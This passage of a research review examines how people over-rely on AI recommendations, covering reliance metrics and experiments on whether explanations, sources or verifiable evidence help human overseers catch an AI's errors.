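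Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance, most published between 2023 and 2025, and found no settled standard. Sixteen reported accuracy, 13 over-reliance, 10 relative AI reliance, nine relative self-reliance and only eight under-reliance. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, which isn't very informative by itself. If an AI is right on seven cases out of ten and a person follows it on seven, the person could be right on as few as four or as many as ten.

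Reporting both of Schemmer's ratios can reveal a trade-off that a combined score would hide. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that used examples led to higher relative AI reliance than those that highlighted features, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation.

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI raised relative AI reliance from 29.6 to 38.9 per cent, a borderline result (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance fell from 71.9 to 69.5 per cent, which could easily be chance. But the figures are also compatible with a fall in self-reliance of about ten points, so they don't justify the inference that people hadn't simply become more willing to follow the AI.

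The two-step method has a larger drawback for studying oversight, which is that it mostly rules out disengagement by making everyone work on the case before they see the advice. The officer with sixty files would have to open each one to give his first answer. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review used a procedure with two or more steps, so researchers can learn much more from this literature about how people weigh advice than about whether they would have checked it.

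Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that deciding first changes the task. It may reduce over-reliance, but it may also anchor people to their first answer, which could explain why so few participants switched to correct advice. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, prefer to study people who see the case and the recommendation together, as many do at work. This is more realistic, but researchers can't tell what each person would have decided alone.

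For numerical judgements, researchers can use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

If a loan officer puts an applicant's risk of default at 20 per cent, the system estimates 60 and she settles on 50, the weight she gave the advice is (50 − 20) ÷ (60 − 20), or 0.75. The weight is 0 if she ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it fully. Whether 0.75 is too high depends on how accurate the advice is. If her estimates and the system's are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, the best weight is 0.5, which gives a simple average of the two.

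### How much each kind of mistake costs

An overseer can follow a system too often, or follow it about as often as they should but on the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these problems by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker. This decision-maker sees the case, the AI's recommendation and the person's initial judgement, and picks whichever of the two answers has the better expected result.

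Suppose an officer and a system disagree on 100 loans. The system is right on 60 of them and the officer on 40, and each correct decision earns one point. The officer follows the system on 70 loans and earns 66 points.

| Score | Points |
|---|---|
| Baseline: always follow whichever of the two is better overall | 60 |
| Benchmark: make the best choice on every loan | 100 |
| Best possible score while following the system on 70 loans | 90 |
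| The officer's actual score | 66 |

Guo and colleagues express each loss as a share of the 40-point gap between the baseline and the benchmark. The reliance loss, from following the system on 70 loans instead of 60, is (100 − 90) ÷ 40 = 0.25. The discrimination loss, from choosing the wrong 70 loans, is (90 − 66) ÷ 40 = 0.6. Training that only persuaded this officer to follow the system less often would address the reliance loss, which is the smaller of the two.

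Guo and colleagues reanalysed Bansal and colleagues' experiment on explanations and found that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but that most of the loss came from poor discrimination. In a second experiment, on predicting whether defendants would be re-arrested, people who decided before seeing the AI's prediction had a smaller reliance loss but a slightly larger discrimination loss. In a third, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker gained little from their judgements, so the experiment could hardly have shown people and AI together doing better than the AI alone.

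The benchmark is difficult to estimate. My example assumes that the evidence always reveals who is right, which is rarely true. When every case is different, we can't directly measure how predictable each outcome was. Guo and colleagues' main estimates are based on treating the known outcomes as foreseeable by an ideal decision-maker, which sets the benchmark high. They report that their conclusions also held with a more cautious benchmark that grouped similar cases.

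The framework can't distinguish between the two loan officers. An officer who followed the system on all 100 loans without reading the files would score 60, with a reliance loss of 1 and a discrimination loss of 0. An officer who read every file but always deferred to the system would get the same result. Guo and colleagues assume that people both consult the AI and form their own view, and they warn that the measurements become inaccurate when people do only one of these.

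### Observing whether people check

To estimate the checking rate, researchers have to record what people do before they decide. Time is the easiest to record, but a long pause may mean careful reading or a distraction, and an expert may need only a few seconds. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study, for example, took longer with the weaker tool but did not reliably open more of each résumé. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) recommends reporting time alongside accuracy, and recording which evidence people inspected and whether they had to inspect it.

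Logs of which sources people open are a more specific measure. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people clicked on a cited source in 1 per cent of visits to pages with an AI-written summary. But these people were searching for their own purposes, and many may have had no reason to verify the answer. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. For each chatbot, the students still hovered over or clicked on fewer than a quarter of the references. The sample is very small, and Ouyang and Narechania note that cursor movements may not capture everything people look at.

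Averages can also hide large differences between people. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) gave people six questions and logged whether they consulted sources outside the chatbot. The two most common patterns were checking on all six questions (82 people) and checking on none (63 people). An average checking rate of 50 per cent may describe almost nobody in a group. If half the officers in a bank check everything and catch 90 per cent of errors, and the other half check nothing, over-reliance is 10 per cent in the first half, 100 per cent in the second and 55 per cent overall.

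Explanations make such logs harder to interpret. An officer who sees "no regular income" beside a summary of the applicant's tax returns can overturn the refusal without opening a file. A drop in opened files could therefore mean that she has stopped checking, or that she now checks on the main screen. Eye tracking could show whether she looked at the summary, but not whether she understood it.

Interventions, such as corrections and overrides, are stronger evidence that someone has engaged with an output. However, an officer who carefully reads sixty sound recommendations and changes none leaves the same record of interventions as one who accepts them all unread. People can also fake engagement, as some of Holstein's participants did.

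Researchers can estimate the checking rate and the catch rate separately if they plant known errors among ordinary outputs and also log which evidence people open, since no single record is enough. A comparison group working without the AI would show how many of the missed errors were simply hard to find. Current experiments rarely go this far. Raees and Papangelis found that studies of methods meant to increase engagement barely measure how people engage with those methods. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, who have no queue of files and no history with the system to make them complacent.

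### Why trust ratings are a poor substitute

Questionnaires are much cheaper than logs, and most of the experiments in the review included some self-report. But trust, which questionnaires can measure, is an attitude to a system, while reliance is what people do with a particular output. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. The officer with sixty files might give the system a low rating and still approve everything it recommends. The students in Skitka's experiment underrated their aid but still followed its wrong instructions.

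Ratings carry some information about how much people rely on an AI. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on the AI also followed its advice more often. The correlation was 0.425, which accounts for about 18 per cent of the variation in how often they followed it. Reported reliance was higher among people who made more use of the explanations and lower among those who made more use of the underlying evidence.

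In Schemmer's experiment, people with higher trust were more likely to switch to correct advice and less likely to resist wrong advice. Their trust ratings therefore reflected a general readiness to follow the AI more than an ability to tell when it was wrong. People with explanations switched to correct advice more often, but average trust was almost identical with and without explanations (4.40 and 4.45 on a seven-point scale), so a researcher who relied on the questionnaire would have missed the change.

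## Do explanations stop people accepting wrong answers?

In most experiments, explaining an AI's output has not stopped people from accepting wrong answers. Explanations tend to make people follow the AI more often, whether it is right or wrong. In some experiments, explanations had no detectable effect on how many wrong answers people accepted, and in a few cases they reduced that number.

In a fair test, some people see the AI's output alone and others see the same output with an explanation. Researchers then measure how often each group accepts right outputs and, separately, how often it accepts wrong ones. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because an explanation that only makes people more likely to accept the AI's output will improve accuracy whenever the AI is usually right.

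### People and AI of similar accuracy

Much of the early evidence in favour of explanations came from studies in which the AI would have done better with no person involved. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found this in every study it reviewed that had reported better decisions with explanations, on tasks such as predicting loan defaults and house prices. In one study, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 51.1 per cent accuracy alone and 74.6 per cent with the AI, but the AI alone scored 87.0 per cent. The explanations may have helped only by persuading people to follow the AI, which was more accurate than they were.

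Bansal and colleagues removed this advantage by choosing questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Online workers judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. About 100 people took part in each condition. The AI was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the logic questions. In pilot studies, people working alone scored 87 per cent on the beer reviews, 85 per cent on the book reviews and 67 per cent on the logic questions. Workers judging reviews earned a bonus for scoring above 90 per cent, which they couldn't reach by copying the AI.

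Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and a confidence figure. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted passages for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions. The experiment therefore tested whether explanations add anything to a confidence figure, which is a harder test than comparing them with a recommendation alone.

Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews, people scored 82 per cent alone, 89 per cent with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88 per cent when the screen also highlighted the words behind the answer. The one-point difference could easily be chance (p = 0.24).

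This flat average combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 reviews, so a one-point gain on those cancels a loss of about five points on the eight it got wrong, which are the ones an overseer is supposed to catch.

If a review opens with praise and ends with a complaint, and the screen highlights the praise, a reader may stop there and miss the complaint. Bansal and colleagues tried to prevent this by also highlighting the best evidence for the opposite answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often on those cases, but their accuracy did not significantly improve. They may have doubted the AI without knowing the right answer.

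Better explanations didn't help either. When one of the researchers chose the highlighted phrases by hand, 53 per cent of participants found the explanations for beer reviews useful, compared with 38 per cent for the AI's own highlights, but they made no more correct decisions. Bansal and colleagues also analysed a sample of participants' descriptions of how they had used the AI. Only 17 people, about 5 per cent, mentioned using an explanation to check the AI's reasoning, while another 29 had used the highlights to skim the text faster. Others may have checked without mentioning it, but the descriptions suggest that participants often used explanations as a shortcut.

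The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, people who saw explanations of its answers did about 5 per cent better than those who saw only its confidence. Most of the AI's mistakes on this task were ones that unaided people rarely made, and participants learned after every review whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people noticed the obvious mistakes and came to rely on the AI less. That could explain why the explanations did no harm, but not why they helped, because people who saw only the confidence figure faced the same mistakes.

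The results changed what researchers expected of explanations, but come from short tasks that used online workers and only two styles of explanation. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) also raises the possibility that explanations fail when checking them takes too much effort.

### A model with a visible fault

An explanation that exposes a serious fault in a model should make the fault easier for an overseer to catch. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a 2023 study in the medical journal *JAMA*. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. They read short case descriptions, with chest X-rays, of patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

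The clinicians assessed two cases alone, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0 per cent. They then assessed six cases with an AI's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw image explanations, which marked the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction.

| Change in accuracy from the baseline | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
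|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy far more than the standard model raised it, and explanations did little to prevent this. Clinicians who saw explanations of the biased model were 2.3 points (before rounding) more accurate than those who did not, but this difference could be due to chance (95 per cent confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The explanations may have helped somewhat, but even a gain of 7.2 points would have left clinicians about four points less accurate than they were with no AI.

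According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed the biased models relying on irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To benefit from an explanation, a clinician had to notice the coloured patch, recognise that the area it marked was irrelevant to the diagnosis, and conclude that the prediction was unreliable. This is difficult because the patch shows which region influenced the prediction, but not which property of that region mattered.

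Explanations made people more willing to accept wrong answers about beer reviews and logic questions, but there is no sign that they had this effect on the clinicians. They only failed to alert the clinicians to wrong predictions. A smaller experiment with specialists also found little benefit from explanations. In the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans were 82.5 per cent accurate alone, 87.7 per cent with an AI's prediction and 88.5 per cent with an explanation as well. The gain from adding an explanation was not statistically significant, and because the conditions came one after another, practice may account for some of the improvement.

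### Written reasons from language models

People shown highlighted words or coloured patches have to work out the reasoning themselves. A language model can write out an argument for its answer, which is easier to follow but can be just as fluent when the answer is wrong. In Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people each answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. They saw answers from a fictional language model, Theta, which was right half the time.

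Each participant saw every combination of right or wrong answer, with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources. Kim and colleagues produced the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, even when it was wrong. The explanations were therefore arguments for an answer the researchers had already chosen, and participants could not learn from them how Theta had reached it.

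| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came without explanations, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones because the questions were deceptive. For each question, fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. Adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers by 11.0 points and with wrong answers by 4.6 points. Kim and colleagues report no reliable difference between these increases, so the results don't show that explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

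The signal detection measures show a similar pattern. If an objection to a wrong answer counts as a hit, these averages give a d′ of −0.33 without an explanation and −0.17 with one, so people were slightly worse than chance at spotting errors in both cases. The criterion, c, rose from 0.61 to 0.86, meaning that people became more reluctant to object. With sources alone, d′ rose to 0.15 and c hardly changed, at 0.55. These figures are rough because they pool everyone's answers, but they suggest that sources improved people's judgement, while explanations mostly made people more likely to agree.

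Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for people who had sources but did not open them. Those who opened sources may already have been more careful. The links were also real and mostly accurate, and Kim and colleagues warn that useless links could make an answer look more trustworthy without helping anyone check it.

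Adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement with right answers again, but also undid most of the improvement on wrong ones. Which display is better depends on how often the AI errs and which kind of mistake matters more. If the percentages in the table held at other error rates, sources alone would produce more correct decisions only when the AI was right less than about 57 per cent of the time. Above that, showing both would produce more, although people would also accept more wrong answers. An organisation that worries mainly about missed errors might still prefer sources alone.

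Some people did read the explanations closely. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still agreed with wrong answers 69.7 per cent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3 per cent when it didn't. Kim and colleagues didn't create the contradictions deliberately, and with only three such questions, something else about them may account for part of the difference.

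A more persuasive tone doesn't necessarily make people agree with an AI more often. In Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues' *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 320 people predicted either whether a person's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a class. They all saw a language model's prediction, which was right roughly 70 per cent of the time. One group saw only the prediction, while the others also saw a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The explanation appeared word by word, and people couldn't respond until it had finished, which made it harder to skip.

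Marusich and colleagues expected more persuasive explanations to increase reliance on the AI and reduce accuracy. However, only the neutral explanation significantly increased reliance compared with showing the prediction alone (p = 0.03). The increase was borderline with mild persuasion and seemed to taper off with extreme persuasion. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

Unchanged accuracy is weak evidence here. If people had followed both right and wrong predictions five percentage points more often, an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time would have raised their accuracy by only two points, which an experiment with 80 people in each group could easily miss. The separate figures for reliance on right and wrong predictions are more informative. Reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and sometimes more, so people who saw explanations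 seemed less able to tell the two apart. However, Marusich and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance.

### Explanations in a real selection process

Those experiments used online volunteers, for whom a wrong answer had no consequences outside the study. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in a real competition, run by the social enterprise platform MIT Solve, for proposals to make health care fairer. The 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about whether 48 proposals should go through to the next round. They worked without AI, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from the language model GPT-4, or with the recommendation and a written rationale.

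Evaluators with any AI help were 19 percentage points more likely to make the decision that the AI recommended than evaluators without it. The effect was strongest when the AI recommended rejection. This comparison combines recommendations with and without explanations, so it can't isolate the effect of the explanations.

An earlier draft, *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, found that evaluators followed explained recommendations 12 percentage points more often than unexplained ones on subjective criteria, which call for personal judgement. Explanations made no significant difference on objective criteria, which evaluators could settle from facts. The results were similar for experts and non-experts.

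The additional agreement did not lead to better decisions. Evaluators with either form of AI matched in-depth expert assessments of the proposals more closely than those without it, but those who saw rationales did no better than those who saw only recommendations. Lane and colleagues also found signs that the rationales led people to reject promising but unconventional proposals more often. Expert assessments are a weaker test than known right answers, because experts can also undervalue an unusual idea.

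Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an August 2026 article from a technology consultancy, is less favourable to explanations. It describes what appears to be a newer analysis of the same experiment, in which unexplained recommendations brought decisions closer to those of four experts, but adding a rationale removed the improvement. People agreed with the AI about 75 per cent of the time with or without a rationale, compared with 54 per cent for evaluators who worked without AI. If the article is right, the rationales worsened decisions by changing which recommendations people followed, particularly rejections, and overall agreement rates would not show this. The article is a second-hand account, so it deserves less weight than the published abstract.

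In the earlier draft, however, evaluators were more likely to overrule a recommendation to fail a proposal on objective grounds when they clicked around more in response to it, especially if it came with a rationale. A written reason may give a careful evaluator something to check. Alternatively, evaluators who already disagreed may have clicked more to look for grounds to object.

### Why a reason makes an answer more convincing

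A common account of these results is that people take the presence and fluency of an explanation as evidence that the AI is competent. This is often sensible with human advisers, because a good explanation is harder to produce for a wrong answer than for a right one. A colleague who can give a clear reason for refusing a loan, for example, has probably read the file.

Bayes' rule shows how much an explanation should change someone's mind:

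odds that the answer is right, after seeing the explanation = odds before × (A ÷ B)

A is the share of right answers that come with a convincing explanation, and B is the share of wrong answers that do. Suppose a loan officer thinks a system is right 80 per cent of the time, or odds of 4 to 1. If she assumes that A is twice B, seeing a convincing explanation raises the odds that the answer is right to 8 to 1, or about 89 per cent. But if the system writes equally convincing explanations for all its answers, A ÷ B is 1, and she should still put the chance that the answer is right at 80 per cent.

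Her mistake would encourage disengagement, because opening the file would seem less worthwhile. It would also encourage automation bias, because she would give the recommendation too much weight if she did open the file.

Kim and colleagues' results fit this account closely. When Theta gave an explanation but no sources, people rated the justification for its answers at 5.52 on a seven-point scale when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Without an explanation, the ratings were 2.58 and 2.81. Explanations therefore made answers seem much better supported, but the ratings barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Twenty-eight participants also wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when it came without an explanation, so they treated a missing explanation as a warning sign.

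Lane and colleagues found that evaluators agreed more with rationales that were persuasive and consistent across criteria. They suggest that people used coherence as a shortcut for judging the recommendation. This would also help explain why rationales had more effect on subjective criteria, where evaluators had fewer facts to check them against. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), suggests that explanations may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

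The effect of persuasion tapered off at the extreme, which is harder to interpret. People may see a neutral explanation as competent advice and an exaggerated one as a sales pitch. But the extreme explanations also contained manipulative language, so the experiment can't show whether the exaggeration or the manipulation put people off.

An explanation could also help and mislead the same person at once. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues looked for both effects in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026). They asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. People gave a first answer, saw the AI's, and could then change their own. The AI was right only half the time because the researchers had tampered with some of its input data. About half the participants also saw which features of the car had influenced the AI's answer.

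After the task, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed, and how responsible they held it for the outcome. Matschak and colleagues estimated how perceived transparency related to the number of times participants switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one.

| Path from perceived transparency | Estimated effect on giving up right answers |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
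| Through trust in the AI's competence | +0.211 |
| Through holding the AI responsible | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

Among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible, those who found it more transparent gave up fewer right answers. But people who found it more transparent also tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible, and both were associated with giving up more right answers. On balance, people who found the AI more transparent gave up more right answers. Perceived transparency, trust and responsibility were not statistically significant predictors of correcting a wrong first answer.

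The experiment supports this theory less firmly than the table suggests. Matschak and colleagues randomised only whether people saw explanations. They measured trust and responsibility afterwards, so people may have reported trusting the AI because they had just followed its advice. Explanations also raised perceived transparency only modestly. The simple correlation between seeing explanations and giving up right answers was about 0.1, which could easily be due to chance in a sample of this size. The results show how explanations might have competing effects, but not that explanations caused more errors here.

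Nearly every study that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed measured whether people relied on an AI's answer, but few directly measured whether people had doubted it. Researchers therefore often infer from people's decisions how an explanation affected their thinking.

### Rejecting the right answers

Explanations can also make people more suspicious, but an experiment by Maria De-Arteaga, Jakob Schoeffer and Niklas Kühl suggests that this suspicion may not fall mainly on wrong answers, where it would help. As Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, the AI in the experiment predicted from a short biography whether someone was a teacher or a professor. Participants read the biographies and could override its predictions. Some explanations highlighted words relevant to the job, such as "research" or "schools", and others highlighted words related to gender, such as "he" or "she".

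People were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when the explanation highlighted gender, because they suspected bias. These overrides were no more accurate than the others, so the explanations didn't help people reject wrong recommendations. De-Arteaga says the explanations didn't make people's decisions fairer either.

The participants had good reason to dislike the AI's method, but its answers could still be right. A system that treats "she" as a sign that someone is a schoolteacher will correctly label many women who are schoolteachers. Rejecting every answer based on "she" would correct some mistakes and introduce others. To do better, participants had to set aside the highlighted word and judge the rest of the biography.

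The loan officer could use the tax returns to refute "no regular income", but other explanations would leave her with the same difficulty. If the screen shows that the system gave weight to the applicant's postcode, she learns something troubling about the system but still doesn't know whether this applicant can repay the loan.

The gendered words made De-Arteaga's participants suspicious, but this didn't help them make better decisions. Jabbour's clinicians got little or no benefit from seeing that the model had used irrelevant parts of an X-ray. A reader may recognise a gendered word as a possible source of bias more easily than a clinician can interpret a coloured patch on a scan. In both experiments, people still needed another way to find the right answer.

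### The wider literature

Romeo and Conti's review of 35 studies with 19,774 participants also found that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users, but are often not enough to improve decisions or reduce automation bias. Explanations that are too technical or too simple may even strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI.

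Romeo and Conti left conference papers out of their review, a serious omission for this question because computer scientists publish much of their peer-reviewed work at conferences. Bansal and colleagues, Kim and colleagues, and De-Arteaga and her co-authors all presented their experiments at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, and Lane and colleagues presented theirs at an information systems conference. The review therefore excludes some of the most direct comparisons of outputs with and without explanations. But because its conclusion doesn't depend on those experiments, its agreement with them is additional evidence.

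## When does an explanation make an error easier to catch?

An explanation can help an overseer catch an error if checking the explanation takes much less effort than doing the task, and if a wrong answer leaves a visible flaw in the explanation. Many of the explanations in the experiments so far met neither condition. A reader can't judge the highlighted words in a beer review without reading the whole review, and a doctor who sees a coloured patch on an X-ray still has to work out the diagnosis.

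Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that effort accounts for many of the cases where explanations failed to reduce overreliance. A person given an AI's answer can accept it, do the task without it, or use the explanation to check it. The researchers argue that earlier experiments mostly used tasks where checking takes about as much effort as doing the task. For example, someone guessing the calories in a photographed meal saves little effort by adding up an AI's estimates for each ingredient.

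A small extension of the cost-benefit model of checking shows how this works. Suppose an AI is wrong one time in five and a mistake is as bad as losing 300 seconds. Someone who accepts every answer unchecked then loses an average of 60 seconds per answer. Someone who checks the explanation spends time checking and, one time in five, also has to solve the problem themselves. The figures in this table are invented.

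| Puzzle and explanation | Accept unchecked | Solve alone | Check first, solve if wrong | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, clear explanation | 60 | 5 | 3 + 1 = 4 | Check, by one second |
| Hard, no explanation | 60 | 120 | not possible | Accept |
| Hard, clear explanation | 60 | 120 | 10 + 24 = 34 | Check |
| Hard, laborious explanation | 60 | 120 | 50 + 24 = 74 | Accept |

People would catch the AI's errors on the easy puzzle with or without an explanation, because solving it takes only five seconds. On the hard puzzle, an explanation gives them a reason to check the AI's answers instead of just accepting them, but only if they can check the explanation quickly.

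### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this account in five studies in which 731 online workers solved mazes. Each maze had four exits, only one of which connected to the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time, close to the 83.5 per cent that people managed alone in pilot studies. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the AI's path to it highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall.

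The mazes were 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. In the first study, with 340 people, highlighted paths reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes but made no detectable difference in the small or medium ones. They also improved accuracy in the largest mazes, although the researchers hadn't planned that analysis.

The study is good evidence that the paths helped in hard mazes, but weaker evidence that they helped more there than in medium ones. On the scale of the statistical model, the estimated reduction was 1.74 in hard mazes (95 per cent interval 0.89 to 2.76) and 0.92 in medium ones (−0.31 to 2.08). These intervals overlap a good deal, and the result for medium mazes doesn't rule out an effect there.

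The second study tested the effect of checking effort more directly. Another 170 people got the AI's path as a list of directions beside the maze, such as "left, up, right, up". The list described the same path as the highlighting, including its mistake, but participants had to trace it square by square to find the wall. In both medium and large mazes, people accepted more wrong answers with the list than with the highlighted path. The list did no better than the suggested exit alone.

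The list of directions did no worse either, whereas the written explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment raised agreement with wrong answers. The directions didn't make the AI seem more competent, perhaps because they don't sound like an argument.

In a third, exploratory study, Vasconcelos and colleagues made the AI's mistakes even more obvious. One display ended the path at the wall it was about to cross. Another turned the path blue from that point on, and nobody who saw it accepted a wrong answer. But only 15 people saw this display, with three wrong answers each. Even if those 45 decisions were independent, the true rate of over-reliance could be as high as 6 per cent. The blue path also requires software that can detect where the AI went wrong, and such software could reject the path without human review.

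The last two studies looked at what people gain from checking. In one, with 114 participants, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents for each hard maze they got right than when they earned one cent. Highlighted paths again reduced over-reliance. In the other, 76 people repeatedly chose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving it with the AI's path as well for fewer credits. The lower amount went up or down after each choice to find the point where they had no preference. They gave up about 17 more credits for a path in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written one. In a medium maze, 19 credits were worth about two cents, so people valued the easier explanation, but the sums were tiny.

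These studies show that over-reliance isn't inevitable and that explanations can reduce it, but they give much less evidence of how often explanations will do so in real use. The stakes were low, and the AI's explanations were ideal for exposing errors, since every wrong answer came with a path through a wall. When a system misreads a bank statement, its explanation doesn't usually reveal the mistake so clearly.

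### Explanations that work as proof

An AI can show how it solved a maze by drawing its path. If the path runs from the start to an exit without crossing a wall, it also proves that the exit is right, whoever drew it. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer in this way. They compare such explanations to solutions of certain computer science problems, which are slow to find but quick to check. For example, it can take a vast number of attempts to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each connection once.

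An inaccurate AI can still be useful if its explanations let people verify its answers. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, a person labels half of the images correctly and an AI labels 10 per cent correctly, but the AI's explanations always reveal whether its label is right. The person accepts the AI's correct labels and labels the remaining images alone, which raises their accuracy to 55 per cent.

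The same form of explanation can let people verify an AI's answer in one task but not in another. If someone asks where Einstein was born and the AI highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia saying that he was born in Ulm, that sentence is enough to confirm the answer. If the AI calls a review positive and highlights some praise in it, the reader still has to check the rest of the review, which may be critical.

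Fok and Weld classified 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanations allowed verification. They judged that the explanations did in five cases, and in all five, people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. The same happened in only three of the other 24 cases, and in those three the AI's answer and confidence figure were enough without an explanation.

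This pattern fits the theory very well, but Fok and Weld made these judgements after the results were known. Verifiability is a matter of degree, so it is easy to find more of it in explanations that worked. A better test would predict a result in advance, and they suggest one using a maze with three exits, where the task is to say which exit is closest to the start. They expect showing only the shortest path to the AI's chosen exit won't help, because the other two might be closer. Showing the shortest path to all three should help, because people can then compare them.

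Banks, courts and hospitals make many decisions that nobody can fully verify at the time. A loan officer can check whether an applicant has a regular income, but not whether the applicant will repay the loan, and two applicants with identical files may turn out differently. An explanation can still expose a false premise. For example, if it cites "no regular income", the officer can find the error in the applicant's tax returns. When the premise is true, the officer has to judge how much it matters, which may be as hard as judging the application without help.

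### Visual puzzles and logic questions

The same kind of explanation can also be easy to check on one task and hard to check on another. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested written explanations on visual puzzles and logic questions. Their participants were university students, who earned 10 shekels for each right answer.

Each puzzle was a grid of shapes with a panel missing. Students worked out the rule behind the grid and chose the missing panel from eight options. In a first experiment, 27 students answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, and finally saw either a written explanation or a heat map of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI. They could change their answer each time. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent when they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8 per cent after the explanation. Their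 confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale when they saw the explanation.

The explanations didn't help students notice the AI's mistakes either. On puzzles where the AI was wrong and a student had initially disagreed with it, students were right 33.7 per cent of the time both before and after they saw the explanation.

Cohen and colleagues then gave ten difficult puzzles to 100 students in five groups of 20. One group worked alone. The other four saw an AI's answers, of which six were right and four wrong. One of these four groups saw only the answers, while the other three also saw a written explanation, a heat map, or the probability that the AI assigned to each option. Students working alone got 24.6 per cent right. The groups with AI got between 53.5 and 60.5 per cent right, and the differences among those four groups were small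 enough to be due to chance.

In a third experiment, 80 students, again in groups of 20, answered ten logic questions from the law school admission test with an AI that was right on six of them. One group saw explanations from an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, who had condensed the explanations of right options from a commercial test-preparation guide and written the ones for wrong options themselves. The table shows how often students in the main groups agreed with the AI when it was right, and how often they recovered from its errors, meaning they rejected a wrong answer and chose the right one.

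| Task and display | Agreed with right answers | Recovered from errors | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, AI-written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
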